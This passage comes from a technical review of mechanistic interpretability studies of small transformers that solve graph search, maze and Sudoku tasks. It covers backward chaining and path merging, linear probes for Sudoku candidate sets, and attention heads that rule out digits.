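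Suppose one register token starts from vertex 6 and another from vertex 3. After four layers, the final position holds 9, 8, 7, 6; the first register token holds 6, 5, 4, 3; and the second holds 3, 2, 1. Layer 5 can join the first two chains at vertex 6, and layer 6 can attach the third at vertex 3, so six layers are now enough.

This works only if the subgoals happen to be in useful places. The register tokens come before the goal in the prompt, and information flows only forwards, so the choice of subgoals can't depend on the goal. Each register position mostly favours one node. Position 36, for example, usually starts from node 6, unless node 6 is a leaf or hasn't yet appeared in the list. *Finding Backward Chaining Circuits in Transformers*, the team's summary of the work, describes the strategy as using extra parallel computation to make up for limited serial computation.

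A linear probe read the expected partial paths from the register positions after layer 4 with an F1 score of about 0.93. To test whether the model uses these paths, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the vectors at those positions with vectors from another tree, in ten runs of 1,000 examples. This had no effect on the model's predictions when the goal was up to four steps away, and very little at five. At greater distances the effect was strong, but smaller than it would be if the model relied only on the partial paths.

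The model also has a cruder rule in its last two layers, which favours children of the current node that are not dead ends. The two heads attend to every edge except those leaving the current node. Each of these edges lowers the logit of its child and raises the logit of its parent. The two effects roughly cancel for most nodes inside the tree, since each is the child in one edge and the parent in another. A leaf is only a child, so its logit falls. The heads skip the edge leading to a child of the current node, so that child's logit isn't lowered, and it rises if the child has children of its own. In the example, the rule would favour vertex 2 over a side branch that ends after one step, but it can't distinguish vertex 2 from a branch that continues.

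This simple rule works well in these trees because a long path uses most of the 16 nodes and leaves few for side branches. The model also needs the rule only at the beginning of a long path. Once it has written the path as far as vertex 4, backward chaining can find the remaining five steps.

Parts of this account are specific to the setup. The model was trained on shuffled edge lists, but the analysis covers only lists ordered from the leaves up to the root. Preliminary checks on other orders suggested similar mechanisms with different register tokens. Each node also has separate tokens for its roles as parent and child, so the model doesn't have to learn to distinguish them.

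### Merging sets of reachable vertices

In a general graph, a vertex can have several parents, so a search backwards from the goal can also have several ways to continue. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) studied directed acyclic graphs, whose edges are one-way and never form a loop. In one example, the edges are 4→1, 8→3, 3→6, 8→4 and 2→3, the start is 8 and the goal is 6, so the model has to output 3, the next vertex on the path. Their main model has six layers with one attention head each and, unlike the tree model, lets every position attend to every other, including later ones.

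Random graphs made poor training data. Saparov and colleagues measure the difficulty of an example by its lookahead, which is the length of the correct path or of the longest competing branch, whichever is shorter. In random graphs the lookahead is usually one or two, and larger values are exponentially rarer. The researchers therefore built a balanced training set in which every lookahead up to 20 is equally common and the competing branches are at least as long as the correct path. They also added vertices and edges to remove giveaways, such as a start vertex with no incoming edges.

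Saparov and colleagues trained each model on 883 million examples with at most 41 vertices. The model trained on random graphs scored 99% on new random graphs. On balanced graphs, it scored 93% at lookahead 4 but only 26% at lookahead 5. The model trained on balanced graphs scored at least 96% on every test set. Another model, trained on balanced graphs only up to lookahead 12, scored 99% at lookahead 13 and 96% at 14, but fell to 49% at 20.

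Their explanation of the successful models is an algorithm they call path merging. The position for each vertex holds a set of vertices reachable from it. Each layer enlarges the set by copying in another one, held at a vertex on the edge of what the first set already covers. On the same path from 1 to 9, the set for vertex 1 grows like this:

- after layer 1: {1, 2}
- after layer 2: {1, 2, 3}
- after layer 3: {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}
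- after layer 4: {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9}

In layer 4, the set for vertex 1 already contains vertex 5, and the set for vertex 5 already extends to vertex 9, so copying the second set into the first adds four steps. This depends on every position growing its set at the same time. Merging covers the eight steps in four layers, while backward chaining needs nine. For a distance of d steps, backward chaining needs d + 1 layers and merging needs ⌈log₂ d⌉ + 1, so doubling the distance adds only one layer to merging. Both counts include only the layers needed to connect the start to the goal, and choosing vertex 2 as the output may take further computation.

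Saparov and colleagues looked for this algorithm by testing attention weights one at a time. They set each weight to zero, or raised it to the largest value in its row, and kept the weights for which this changed the output or a later weight that mattered. They then changed vertex labels and position codes in the input to see which ones each remaining attention operation depended on. They counted an example as explained if, for every vertex on the correct path, an unbroken series of merges carried that vertex's information from the first layer to the final position in the last layer.

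By this standard, path merging explained 92% to 99% of examples across the test sets for the model trained on balanced data, and at most 5% for an untrained network. For the model trained on random graphs, it explained close to 100% of examples at short lookaheads and around half at long ones, roughly where the model's accuracy dropped.

These percentages show how often a complete series of merges exists, but not that nothing else contributes. The procedure discards operations that don't fit the hypothesis, and the paper acknowledges that other heuristics may also be running on some examples. Brinkmann and colleagues' causal scrubbing tests this more strictly, because it randomises whatever the hypothesis leaves out and checks that performance holds.

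The merges were also less efficient than in the example. Only 69% to 86% of those in the balanced model joined the largest sets available. Six layers of perfect merging would reach 32 steps, but training never required more than 20, so it didn't require the model to use its full depth. Saparov and colleagues say this is why training up to lookahead 12 didn't produce a method that works at 20.

The sets can equally well hold the vertices from which a given vertex is reachable, so that the search runs backwards. This is apparently what happens in the balanced model, where each vertex along the correct path mostly copied from the vertex one step before it in layers 1 and 2, two steps before it in layer 3 and four steps before it in layer 4. The direction was less consistent in the model trained up to lookahead 12, where layers 1 and 4 searched backwards and layers 2 and 3 searched mostly forwards.

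### Larger graphs and larger models

Learning became unreliable as the graphs grew. For each maximum graph size, Saparov and colleagues trained 14 eight-layer models from different random starting points, each on 236 million examples. The proportion that reached 99.5% accuracy on the training data fell almost to zero on the largest graphs. Eight layers of perfect merging would reach 128 steps, further than any path in these graphs, so a lack of depth can't explain why training often failed.

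Adding parameters didn't help either. On graphs of up to 31 vertices, models with 0.9 million to 60.4 million parameters showed no clear relation between size and the amount of training needed to find the solution. Larger models were only faster to reach the plateau that comes before the solution. Adding parameters also didn't help models with rotary positions and forward-only attention, a design closer to that of current language models, or models that received each edge as an English sentence such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus".

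The paper concludes that increasing scale alone will not produce robust search. Its experiments support a narrower claim, because they stop at 60 million parameters and the scaling runs mainly vary the network's width. The paper leaves open the possibility that much larger models, a curriculum of gradually harder examples, or networks that loop over their layers would do better.

A transformer that writes out its search does not need many layers, but larger graphs are still harder to learn. A three-layer transformer could learn to continue a written depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before backing up, at every graph size tested. Bigger models needed fewer examples, but each example required so much more computation that the total did not fall. In another format, the model alternated between selecting a visited vertex with unexplored children and naming one of those children.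 It selected vertices well but was poor at naming children on large graphs, even though naming a child seems the simpler step.

### Later work on learned graph search

Studies from 2025 and 2026 support the idea that search distance can grow exponentially with depth, though they don't repeat either dissection on a new model. The closest match to path merging comes from Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*. Their models receive a graph as an adjacency matrix A, a table with a 1 wherever an edge joins two vertices and along the diagonal, and predict which pairs of vertices are connected. An entry of Aᵏ is positive exactly when k steps or fewer join the two vertices. In their simplified transformer, a layer computes

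Attn(h) = (1/n) ReLU(h W hᵀ) h

where h holds the current vectors, n is the number of vertices and W is a matrix of learned weights. If h contains A and W is the identity, the output contains A·A·A = A³, so each layer triples the distance. In terms of sets, a vertex whose set extends r steps can attend to any vertex whose set overlaps with its own, up to 2r steps away, and copy a set that extends r steps further. After L layers the reach is 3ᴸ. Two layers cover nine steps, enough for the eight-step path, although the matrix already supplies the neighbours that a model reading an edge list must first collect.

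This limit held in trained models. Simplified transformers with two layers were at least 99% accurate only for pairs within nine steps, and those with three layers only for pairs within 27. But a model can also fail to learn the algorithm. Standard two-layer transformers trained on random 20-vertex graphs did almost perfectly on new random graphs but almost always failed on graphs made of two separate ten-vertex chains, where no distance exceeds nine. They had learned to predict a connection when both vertices have many edges. Ye and colleagues show that training pairs beyond the model's reach encourage this shortcut, and that restricting the data to graphs within reach led both kinds of transformer to learn the algorithm. Saparov and colleagues' remedy was instead to add harder examples, but a lookahead of 20 is still within the 32 steps that six layers of merging can cover.

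*Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (2025) tests a simpler task, in which the model follows a chain of facts for a fixed number of steps. A three-layer transformer was 100% accurate at three steps, 46.1% at four and 25.1% at five. If the first layer collected the facts and each later layer followed one step, the model could follow only two steps, so it must combine partial chains. The paper's theory predicts that four steps are possible only when the facts come in a suitable order, for instance with the third fact after the second and fourth. That would make sense if each position can attend only to earlier ones.

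In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) prove that two layers of modest width are enough for depth-first search with a written trace, whereas a single layer would need a width and precision that grow with the square of the number of vertices. The first layer of their construction copies each edge's source to the position of its target, as the first layer of Brinkmann and colleagues' model does. Their networks with k ≥ 3 layers can look ahead 1 + 2ᵏ⁻³ steps, or nine steps with six layers. They prove that gradient training can find the two-layer version given suitable data, but for the deeper networks they show only that the right weights exist.

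*Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) adds theoretical support for backward chaining by showing that a one-layer transformer can learn to find paths in trees if it first writes the path from the goal up to the root and then reverses it. The written steps take the place of the layers in Brinkmann and colleagues' model.

Some path-finding transformers don't use any of these algorithms. *Spectral Journey* (2025) describes models that find shortest paths using distances between the vectors that represent edges. It also cites earlier models that were trained to find any path in a directed acyclic graph and relied similarly on distances between vertices.

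### From trees to mazes

Neither dissection was of a maze solver, and the maze studies by Ivanitskiy, Spies and their colleagues do not report backward chaining or path merging. Spies and colleagues did not trace how connection features become a route in the five layers after the first.

Backward chaining could not work unchanged in mazes. Each edge in Brinkmann and colleagues' trees lists the parent first, so there is always exactly one way up. Maze connections have no direction, so a target in the middle of a corridor has two open neighbours, and nothing nearby shows which one leads to the start. Path merging avoids this problem because sets can grow in every direction at once.

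The number of layers also favours merging. With six layers, Stan and Terry could climb only five steps, whereas merging could cover 32. A route in a 5×5 maze can be up to 24 steps long. But their attention passes information only forward, so the semicolon after an early connection can't collect anything from connections later in the list. Merging therefore could not run everywhere at once, as it does in Saparov and colleagues' main model. Causal scrubbing could test for either algorithm directly by exchanging internal vectors between mazes that have the same cell a given number of steps before the target but differ everywhere else.

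## How does a Sudoku transformer keep track of which digits are still possible?

Each digit placed in a Sudoku grid can remove a candidate from up to 20 other cells, whereas the walls of a maze stay the same while a model writes its route. A conventional Sudoku solver keeps a list of candidates for every cell and updates these lists after each move. A transformer can't edit the vectors it computed at earlier tokens, so after each placement it has to derive the current state from the clues and the moves so far.

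Two studies have looked for candidate sets in transformers trained on Sudoku. Both use models with eight layers, eight attention heads per layer, a 576-dimensional residual stream and 3,456 neurons per MLP layer. The puzzles come from the same public collection of three million. The models differ mainly in the traces they learned from.

### One architecture, two kinds of trace

Shah, Dikkala and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles*, trained their model on the moves of a solver that never guesses. The solver has seven strategies, but only naked singles and hidden singles fill a cell. The other five narrow down which digits a cell could hold. One of these is the naked pair. If two cells in a row can each hold only 1 or 9, those digits must go there, so the solver rules them out for the other cells in the row.

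Shah and colleagues kept the 1.9 million puzzles that this solver could finish and trained on 1.8 million of them. The trace lists the filled cells in the solver's order, using three tokens for each cell (row, column and digit), and leaves out the eliminations in between. The order mattered a great deal for accuracy. When the model wrote the most probable token at every step, it solved 87.18% of the test puzzles completely. A search that kept the five most probable partial solutions raised this to 94.21%.

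The model that Kniazev and Fijalkow studied also learned to guess, from traces that include failed branches. Its training largely follows *Teaching Transformers to Solve Combinatorial Problems through Efficient Trial & Error* (Giannoulis, Pantis and Tzamos, 2025), which found that simple rules and a single guess are enough to solve about 99.8% of randomly generated boards. Kniazev and Fijalkow replaced that study's special loss function with the ordinary next-token loss and trained on 2.7 million puzzles. Their model correctly completed 97.5% of 150,000 held-out grids. This result isn't directly comparable with Shah and colleagues', because they filtered out puzzles that need more than their seven strategies, and their model, unlike this one, can't withdraw a wrong guess.

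### Candidate sets in the output scores

Shah and colleagues read candidate sets from their model's logits. They stopped at some state of the grid, chose an empty cell and fed the model that cell's row and column tokens, whether or not the model would have chosen the cell itself. The next token then had to be a digit. If f is the solver's candidate set for the cell and k is the number of digits in it, the model's set m consists of the k digits with the highest logits, and

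overlap = |f ∩ m| / |f|

For example, if the solver allows 2, 5 and 8 and the model's top three digits are 5, 2 and 3, the overlap is two thirds. The overlap averaged over all empty cells was 93.19% when 35 cells were filled, 94.81% at 50, 96.60% at 60 and 99.37% at 75.

These numbers are much higher than a model would get by always ranking the correct digit first and the other eight in random order. Such a model's expected overlap would be between 50% and 60% for cells with two to five candidates. So the trained model must usually rank digits that are wrong but still possible above digits that the rules exclude. Its training doesn't directly reward this, since the trace includes a cell only once the solver has determined its digit.

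But the solver supplies k, so the overlap doesn't test whether the model's logits show where the list of candidates ends. In a cell with three candidates, the fourth-ranked digit could have almost the same logit as the third, and the overlap would still be 100%. A model that separates possible from impossible digits should leave a gap in the logits after the last candidate.

The averages also include only puzzles that the model solved correctly. At 87% accuracy, this leaves out about one puzzle in eight, and those are the puzzles where the model is most likely to have lost track of the candidates. The test also gets easier towards the end of a puzzle. With 75 cells filled, most of the six empty cells probably have only one candidate left, and a perfect overlap for such a cell just means that the model got the digit right.

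The 93% overlap also doesn't show whether the model has learned more than basic elimination, which crosses out the digits already in a cell's row, column and box. The solver's candidate sets can be smaller than the ones this leaves, because strategies such as the naked pair remove more digits. A model that did only basic elimination would still match the solver wherever the two kinds of set agree, and Shah and colleagues don't report how often they differ.

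The paper's abstract describes this result as linear probing, but the analysis trains no probe, as the paper points out. It uses the model's own output scores, so nobody can object that the analyst trained the readout to find the candidate sets. However, the scores show only what the model computes for one cell after receiving that cell's row and column. The model might compute each ranking on demand, without ever holding the candidates for the whole grid.

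### Rows, columns and boxes instead of cells

Kniazev and Fijalkow looked for information about the whole grid in a single vector, the residual stream at the marker that ends the clues. As at the path marker in the maze prompts, anything specific to the puzzle must have arrived there through attention. They trained three families of linear probes there:

- 81 probes for the contents of each cell
- 729 probes for whether a given digit is a candidate in a given cell
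- 243 probes for whether digit d is already present in substructure S, one for each of nine digits in 27 rows, columns and boxes

Probes for the contents of the cells levelled off at about 80% accuracy, even though the clues state those contents directly. The other two families of probes were essentially perfect in the middle layers. In the same layers, probes also identified perfectly which cells were filled, so the model represents that a cell has a digit more clearly than it represents which digit.

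Presence facts contain less information than the full grid. For example, one board could have its only 9s at row 1, column 1 and row 2, column 4, while another has its only 9s at row 1, column 4 and row 2, column 1. Both boards have a 9 in rows 1 and 2, in columns 1 and 4, and in the top-left and top-middle boxes, so their presence facts about 9 are identical even though the 9s are in different cells.

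The lost information isn't needed to solve the rest of the puzzle. The possible ways to complete a grid depend only on which cells are empty and which digits each row, column and box still lacks. A solver with those facts can find every naked and hidden single, and could in principle apply any harder strategy, without knowing which digit is in each filled cell. In Othello, by contrast, the legal moves depend on the colour of each disc. This difference may be why the Othello model represents individual squares and the Sudoku model represents groups of cells.

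A probe could reach 80% accuracy even if the model doesn't store most cells' contents. A filled cell's digit must appear in its row, column and box, so a probe that combines information about all three could rule out any digit missing from one of them and often infer the contents from the few digits that remain. The model still has access to the exact contents, because the clue tokens remain in the sequence and an attention head can attend to them.

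### How three presence facts make a candidate

For a digit d and an empty cell, let p_row, p_col and p_box each be 1 if d is already present in that substructure and 0 if it isn't. The digit is a candidate only if all three are 0, which is the same as requiring

½ − (p_row + p_col + p_box) > 0

In the earlier example, the cell at row 3, column 5 has 1, 2 and 3 in its row, 4, 5 and 6 in its column, and 7 in its box. For the digit 8, all three facts are 0 and the score is ½, so 8 is a candidate. For 2, the row fact is 1 and the score is −½, so 2 is ruled out. A digit present in both the row and the box would score −1½, which is also negative, so it would be ruled out too.

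Whether a digit is still possible therefore depends on whether a sum crosses a threshold, which a linear probe can compute. Additional reasons to exclude the digit only push the sum further in the same direction. The colour of an Othello disc did not fit this pattern for the first linear probes, because "mine" and "yours" swapped colours whenever the player changed.

If the residual stream contains the three presence facts at roughly constant strength, a candidate probe will succeed even if the model never stores candidate sets separately. Candidate and presence probes would both be perfectly accurate whether the model stores 729 candidate facts or 243 presence facts, but the probes' directions can distinguish the two cases.

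Suppose the candidate direction for a cell and a digit is the sum of three parts, one each for its row, column and box:

u(r, c, d) = a(r, d) + b(c, d) + g(box, d)

Suppose also that all the parts have the same length, ℓ, and are at right angles to one another. The squared length of u is then 3ℓ². If two cells share a row but no column or box, only the row part is common to both directions, so their dot product is ℓ². The cosine similarity, which is the dot product divided by the two lengths, is

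ℓ² / 3ℓ² = 1/3

The directions for two cells should have a cosine of 2/3 if the cells share two substructures and 0 if they share none. If the model instead gave every cell its own independent direction, all of these cosines would be near 0.

Kniazev and Fijalkow measured the similarities between their candidate probes for the same digit. By layer 6 they are very close to the prediction:

| What the two cells share | Predicted | Layer 3 | Layer 6 | Layer 8 |
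|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row and box | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Column and box | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Row only | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Column only | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Box only | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| None of these | 0 | −0.06 | −0.02 | 0.12 |

The last row leaves out cells whose boxes lie side by side or one above the other. At layer 6 those cells had a similarity of about 0.05, slightly more than the simple sum predicts.

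At layer 3 the pattern is less regular. The probe directions for two cells in the same row of the same box are nearly the same, with a cosine of 0.89, so the probes barely distinguish the cells' columns. Sharing a box also affects similarity more than sharing a row or column. At layer 8 the cosines between unrelated cells rise again, which suggests that the last layer adds other information.

The close match at layer 6 is better evidence for substructures than the accuracy scores are, because nobody trained the probes to have these angles. The match also makes sense because the stream's 576 dimensions can't hold 729 directions that are all at right angles, but can hold 243 presence directions and another 81 for filled cells. The limit isn't strict, since models can use overlapping directions, as the Manhattan taxi model does for its 4,516 intersections, but the Sudoku model has less need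 for them.

Even so, whether a digit is in a row is a simple function of the clues, and a probe might find it even if the model had learned little about Sudoku. The unembedding vectors of the 729 placement tokens, at the output end of the network, are evidence that the model did learn something. Kniazev and Fijalkow found that the vectors for two placements of the same digit had a similarity of about 0.2 if the placements shared a row and 0.37 if they shared a row and a box. Logically unrelated placements had similarities close to 0. The model has no access to the row numbers in token names such as `R3C5=9` and `R3C8=9`, so it must have learned from the traces that these placements concern the same row.

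The similarities are smaller for the unembedding than for the candidate probes. Placements of the same digit that share only a box have a similarity of 0.07, much less than those that share a row or column. Placements of different digits in the same cell have a similarity of about 0.22. The model's output therefore also has a common component for each cell, which isn't needed to describe the candidate directions above.

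It is unknown whether Shah and colleagues' model, which was trained without backtracking, organises the grid in the same way. Kniazev and Fijalkow examined one model and didn't test whether the structure also appears in such models. The two input formats give some reason to expect differences. Shah and colleagues write each cell's row and column as separate tokens but leave its box implicit. Their model more often overlooked cells that were easy to fill because of the box constraint, and they suggest the input format as a possible cause. Kniazev and Fijalkow use a single token for each placement, so rows, columns and boxes are all implicit.

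### A change at layer 4

The probes' error for presence facts falls close to zero at layer 4 and stays there through the last layer. Kniazev and Fijalkow see a sharp transition here between layers that build the representation and layers that use it. The cosine similarities partly support this. Between layers 3 and 4, the similarity of cells that share only a box drops from 0.56 to 0.33, the value expected from the simple sum, but the other similarities don't settle until layer 6.

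Building and using can't be completely separate stages, because some attention heads in layers 4 to 6 already contribute to the next placement while the geometry is still becoming more regular. These heads specialise in particular rows, columns or boxes and lower the logits of digits already present there.

At the last layer, the presence probes still work but the candidate probes become much less accurate. This can happen even if candidacy is only a threshold on three presence facts. A presence probe only has to get a yes-or-no answer right, but a weighted sum of three facts is reliable only if each fact appears at a fairly consistent strength. If a digit's presence in a row sometimes adds 1 to the sum and sometimes 5, the row probe can be perfect while the sum becomes unreliable. The last layer also adds strong signals for the next placement, which could distort the sum.

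### Editing the grid inside the model

To test whether the model uses the presence facts, Kniazev and Fijalkow subtracted their directions from the residual stream. For a substructure S and a digit d, the edit is

x′ = x − α w(S, d)

where x is the original vector, α sets the strength of the edit and w(S, d) is the direction for "d is still available in S". This is the presence direction with its sign reversed, because a digit is available in a row exactly when it isn't yet present there. If the model relies on this information, the edit should make it treat d as already used in S and stop it from placing d there.

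An edit at layer 4 lowered the average logit of the targeted placement from 16.8 to −7.9. The model's top choice changed in 99.7% of cases. The new top choice was a valid placement on the original board in 72.7% of cases and an invalid one in about 27%.

The drop in the logit is more informative than the change in the top choice, because even an edit at the earliest layer changed the top choice in 98.7% of cases, although the clean presence facts don't form until later. The logit drops were between 9 and 15 at the three earliest layers, rose to almost 24 at the next one, peaked at layer 4 and then declined slowly to 19. This fits a representation that forms in the middle of the network, since later layers can overwrite an early edit with the true facts and fewer layers remain to respond to a late edit. The patching results number the layers from 0 to 7 and the probe results from 1 to 8, so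 the peak at layer 4 may be at layer 5 in the probe results.

In one puzzle, the only naked single was an 8 at row 2, column 6, and the model gave that placement a probability of almost 1. When the edit marked 8 as used in row 2, that probability fell to almost 0 and the model preferred other digits in the same cell, all of which were invalid. Edits for the column and for the box had the same effect. The edits apparently didn't affect how the model had selected the cell, so it still had to put some digit there.

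A few moves later, the same puzzle had several hidden singles available, and the model favoured a 4 at row 5, column 9. An edit then marked 4 as used in column 9. After the edit, other correct placements became more probable, but so did a 4 at row 5, column 8. The model seems to have shifted towards another cell in row 5 because the row still needed a 4. That placement was wrong, since the original 4 was a hidden single and no other cell in the row could take it.

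It's hard to say what the right answer would have been in these cases, because the edited state doesn't correspond to any Sudoku grid. Each 9 is the only one in its row, column and box, so the number of rows containing a 9 must equal the number of columns and the number of boxes containing one. Marking 9 as present in one more row, without changing anything else, breaks this equality. In Othello, Nanda and colleagues could compare the model's moves with the legal moves on the altered board, but here there is no such board. A more demanding test would change a row, a column and a box together, so that the edit matched placing a digit in a particular cell.

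An edit this strong might also disrupt the model for reasons unrelated to the direction's meaning. Kniazev and Fijalkow acknowledge that their causal evidence for the directions comes from a single patching protocol. The results would be more convincing if compared with the effects of random directions of equal length. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) could read facts from a recurrent Sudoku solver with about 90% accuracy, but removing the probe directions had no more effect than random controls. The transformer often switched to other valid placements after the edit, which is some evidence against simple disruption. The row, column and box edits also affected the expected digit, which a general loss of function wouldn't explain.

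### Following the facts through a trace

Kniazev and Fijalkow trained all the probes on the marker at the end of the clues, before the model had placed any digits. They then applied the substructure probes, without retraining, to every later token in the trace to test whether the same directions keep their meaning. The share of exactly correct readings fell as the grid filled up. But the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a probe scores a random true case above a random false one, stayed at about 1 for layers 4 to 7 and fell only to about 0.98 at layer 8.

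Accuracy and AUC can diverge because only accuracy depends on a threshold. Suppose a probe gives available digits a score of +3 and used digits −3 at the end of the clues. With the threshold at zero, it classifies every digit correctly. If both scores have risen by 4 later in the trace, to +7 and +1, the probe classifies every digit as available. The available digits still score higher, so the AUC is still 1, and moving the threshold to 4 would make every classification correct again.

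Kniazev and Fijalkow attribute the loss of accuracy to the probe's offset, which no longer suits the later tokens. The share of cases in which a digit is available does fall, from about 40% at the start to about 10% after 30 steps. But that change alone wouldn't cause errors in a probe that cleanly separates available from unavailable digits, so the scores must also shift as the trace grows. At layer 8 they shift so far that, by the end, the probes misclassify almost every case with high confidence, even though they still rank the cases nearly perfectly.

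This result shows that the model uses the same directions for the same facts throughout the solution, but not that it can read them as easily late in the trace as at the start. The neurons in later layers have fixed offsets too, so they must either work despite the shift or receive another signal that cancels it.

Guesses are harder to track because the placements that follow from a guess stay in the input after it fails. The trace only marks the failure, and the model has to stop counting those placements while still counting the clues and earlier moves. In one example, the cell at row 6, column 7 could hold 1 or 5. The model guessed 5, which led to a contradiction. At the marker that opened the next guess, a probe decoded 5 as no longer available in column 7. After the model had placed a 1 in the cell, the probe decoded 5 as available again.

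The first of these readings is wrong about the grid. The failed guess ruled out a 5 in that one cell, but the column still needed a 5 somewhere else. The direction may briefly mean something closer to "don't write 5 here next", which would help the model avoid repeating its mistake. Or the model may still have been counting the withdrawn 5, although this alone wouldn't explain why the digit became available again one placement later. With only one example and no intervention on the direction at that point, it is hard to tell which explanation is right. The mechanism that cancels withdrawn placements is also still unknown.

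## How does a Sudoku transformer choose its next move?

Even when a solver knows which digits are still possible in every cell, it has to choose which cell to fill next. Early in a puzzle, many empty cells have several candidates, so the solver has to find a cell whose digit it can already work out, and then work out the digit. Shah and colleagues' model outputs the two separately, writing a cell's row and column before its digit. Their experiments on solving order give some idea of how hard each part is.

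### Finding the cell and finding the digit

Shah and colleagues trained the same architecture on solutions in three different orders and tested two of the models with hints. At each step, the solver picked the easiest cell on the current board, the researchers fed its row and column to the model, and the model wrote only the digit.

| Order of cells in training | Cells correct | Whole puzzles correct | Cells correct with hints |
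|---|---|---|---|
| Top-left to bottom-right | 58.64% | 7.2% | not tested |
| Random | about 52% | about 1% | 54.57% |
| Solver's order | 94.23% | 87.18% | 99.02% |

A model that fills the grid from the top left has to start with the first empty cell, even if that cell's digit depends on a long chain of other placements. It can't write those placements down first, so it has to work out the digit in one pass through its eight layers. The solver's order lets the model fill easy cells first and use them as input for the harder ones.

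With hints, the error rate of the model trained on the solver's order drops from 5.77% to 0.98%, which eliminates about five sixths of its wrong digits. Shah and colleagues conclude that the model's main difficulty is finding an easy cell. The conclusion seems right, but the comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because each wrong digit makes further mistakes more likely. One bad choice of cell can therefore lead to many wrong digits, and a hint that prevents the first mistake also prevents the later ones it would have caused.

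Working out the digit can be hard too, because the trace leaves out the solver's eliminations. For example, one of the solver's strategies, the XY-wing, applies when a cell that can hold only 1 or 2 shares one substructure with a cell that can hold only 1 or 3, and another with a cell that can hold only 2 or 3. Whichever digit the first cell takes, one of the other two must be a 3, so the solver rules out 3 in every cell that shares a substructure with both. The model would have to do something equivalent internally. Most placements probably don't need such complex reasoning, and the 99.02% doesn't show how well the model handles the ones that do.

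Hints barely helped the model trained on random order. With them, it got almost half the digits wrong in the cells the solver rated easiest, so a model must also learn how to work out digits by training on the solver's order. Shah and colleagues suggest that a model trained on random cells has to attempt many very hard deductions, so it may fail to learn the easy ones.

Beam search, which keeps several partial solutions at once, also improves the choice of cell. With three partial solutions, the model solved 91.36% of puzzles, and with five, its cell accuracy rose to 98.03%, about a percentage point below the result with hints. So a good cell is often among the model's top options even when it isn't the first. The model solved about half of the hardest puzzles, for which a separate rating program needed between 3 and 3.5 guesses on average.

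How much a bad order lowers accuracy also depends on the puzzle. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with Zebra puzzles, in which clues such as "Randy lives in the gold house" determine who has which house, drink and so on. The model solved 91.17% of puzzles completely with the solver's order, 79.36% with a fixed order and almost none with a random order. The researchers attribute the fixed order's relatively high score to the many small puzzles in the test set, which need less deduction.

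### Does the order have to be the solver's?

Masked diffusion models are a useful comparison because they learn to fill in hidden cells in any order. In *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best* (2025), such a model solved 6.88% of Sudoku puzzles with the standard procedure and 89.49% when it always filled the cell with the largest gap in probability between its top two digits. Both results came from the same network, so it had learned to work out easy cells despite training without a sensible order. Shah and colleagues' explanation for their random-order model therefore can't hold for every kind of network. A diffusion model can also use the whole board at every position, which may make the digits easier to learn.

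The best order for a network to fill in cells may not be the one a person would follow. *Scheduling Thoughts* (2026) trained a small network to choose the order for a billion-parameter diffusion model. The model solved 91.8% of puzzles with the learned order, compared with 76.6% with an expert order based on Shah and colleagues' solving logic. *On the Generation Order in GFlowNets* (2026), which studies models that build a solution one piece at a time, found that a solver's order speeds up learning. At one point in training, 98.60% of digits were correct with the solver's order, compared with about 96.5% with fixed orders. The orders the models learned themselves only partly matched the solver's.

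On hard puzzles, the order in which a solver fills cells doesn't reliably show which cells are easy. As *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) points out, a solver that has run out of forced moves guesses a digit for some cell and finds out only later whether it was right. A network that follows this order but can't backtrack has to choose the final digit immediately. With two solver-derived orders, the models in that study filled only about 58% to 63% of the blank cells correctly.

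### Heads that rule digits out

Each placement token in Kniazev and Fijalkow's model contains both a cell and a digit, so the model has to choose them together. For naked singles, though, it internally ranks the digits within each cell first and then selects a cell, which is the opposite order from Shah and colleagues' format.

The ranking depends partly on attention heads in the middle layers. Kniazev and Fijalkow averaged these heads' attention at the end-of-clues marker across 6,400 puzzles. Many heads concentrate on one box, or on a strip of three boxes across or down the grid. Several heads can share a region, and some attend more to one part of their region than to the rest.

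Direct logit attribution shows what such a head contributes. For example, if a head covers three neighbouring columns and one already has a 9, the head lowers the logits for 9 throughout that column and slightly raises them in the other two, where the other boxes in the strip must have their 9s. If a column has no 9 yet, the head raises the logits for 9 throughout it.

A simplified sum shows how these contributions can rank the digits. In the earlier example, the cell at row 3, column 5 has 1, 2, 3 and 8 in its row, 4, 5 and 6 in its column, and 7 in its box. Suppose one head each for the row, the column and the box adds 1 to the score of every missing digit and subtracts 1 from the score of every digit already there. The 9 is missing from all three, so it gets +3. Every other digit is missing from two and present in one, so it gets +1. The sum therefore ranks 9 first, even though each head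 attends to only one substructure.

Kniazev and Fijalkow tested three heads by replacing each head's output at the marker with its average over 1,280 puzzles. This raised the logits of illegal placements in the head's own region:

| Region the head covers | Layer | Change in its region | Change in a comparison region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columns 4–6 | 4 | +1.43 | −0.17 |
| Rows 7–9 | 5 | +1.69 | −0.22 |
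| Central box | 6 | +0.94 | −0.11 |

A rise of 0.94 in an illegal placement's logit makes it about 2.6 times as likely relative to a placement whose logit doesn't change, and a rise of 1.69 makes it about 5.4 times as likely. The contrast between regions is good evidence that each head enforces the rules mainly where it attends. These effects are small compared with the drop of almost 25 logits when the researchers marked a digit as already present in a cell's row, column and box. Other heads cover some of the same regions, so removing one head probably leaves most of the suppression in place.

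Kniazev and Fijalkow don't fully explain how the heads find their targets. A head that covers rows 7 to 9 has to pick out placements in those rows from the earlier tokens, even though a placement such as `R8C2=5` is a single token with no separate part for the row. The head might always attend more to certain tokens, just as the first-layer heads in the maze model Stan attend more to cells of one chessboard colour. Analysing the query and key weights, as was done for Stan, could test this.

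### Choosing a cell by raising all its digits

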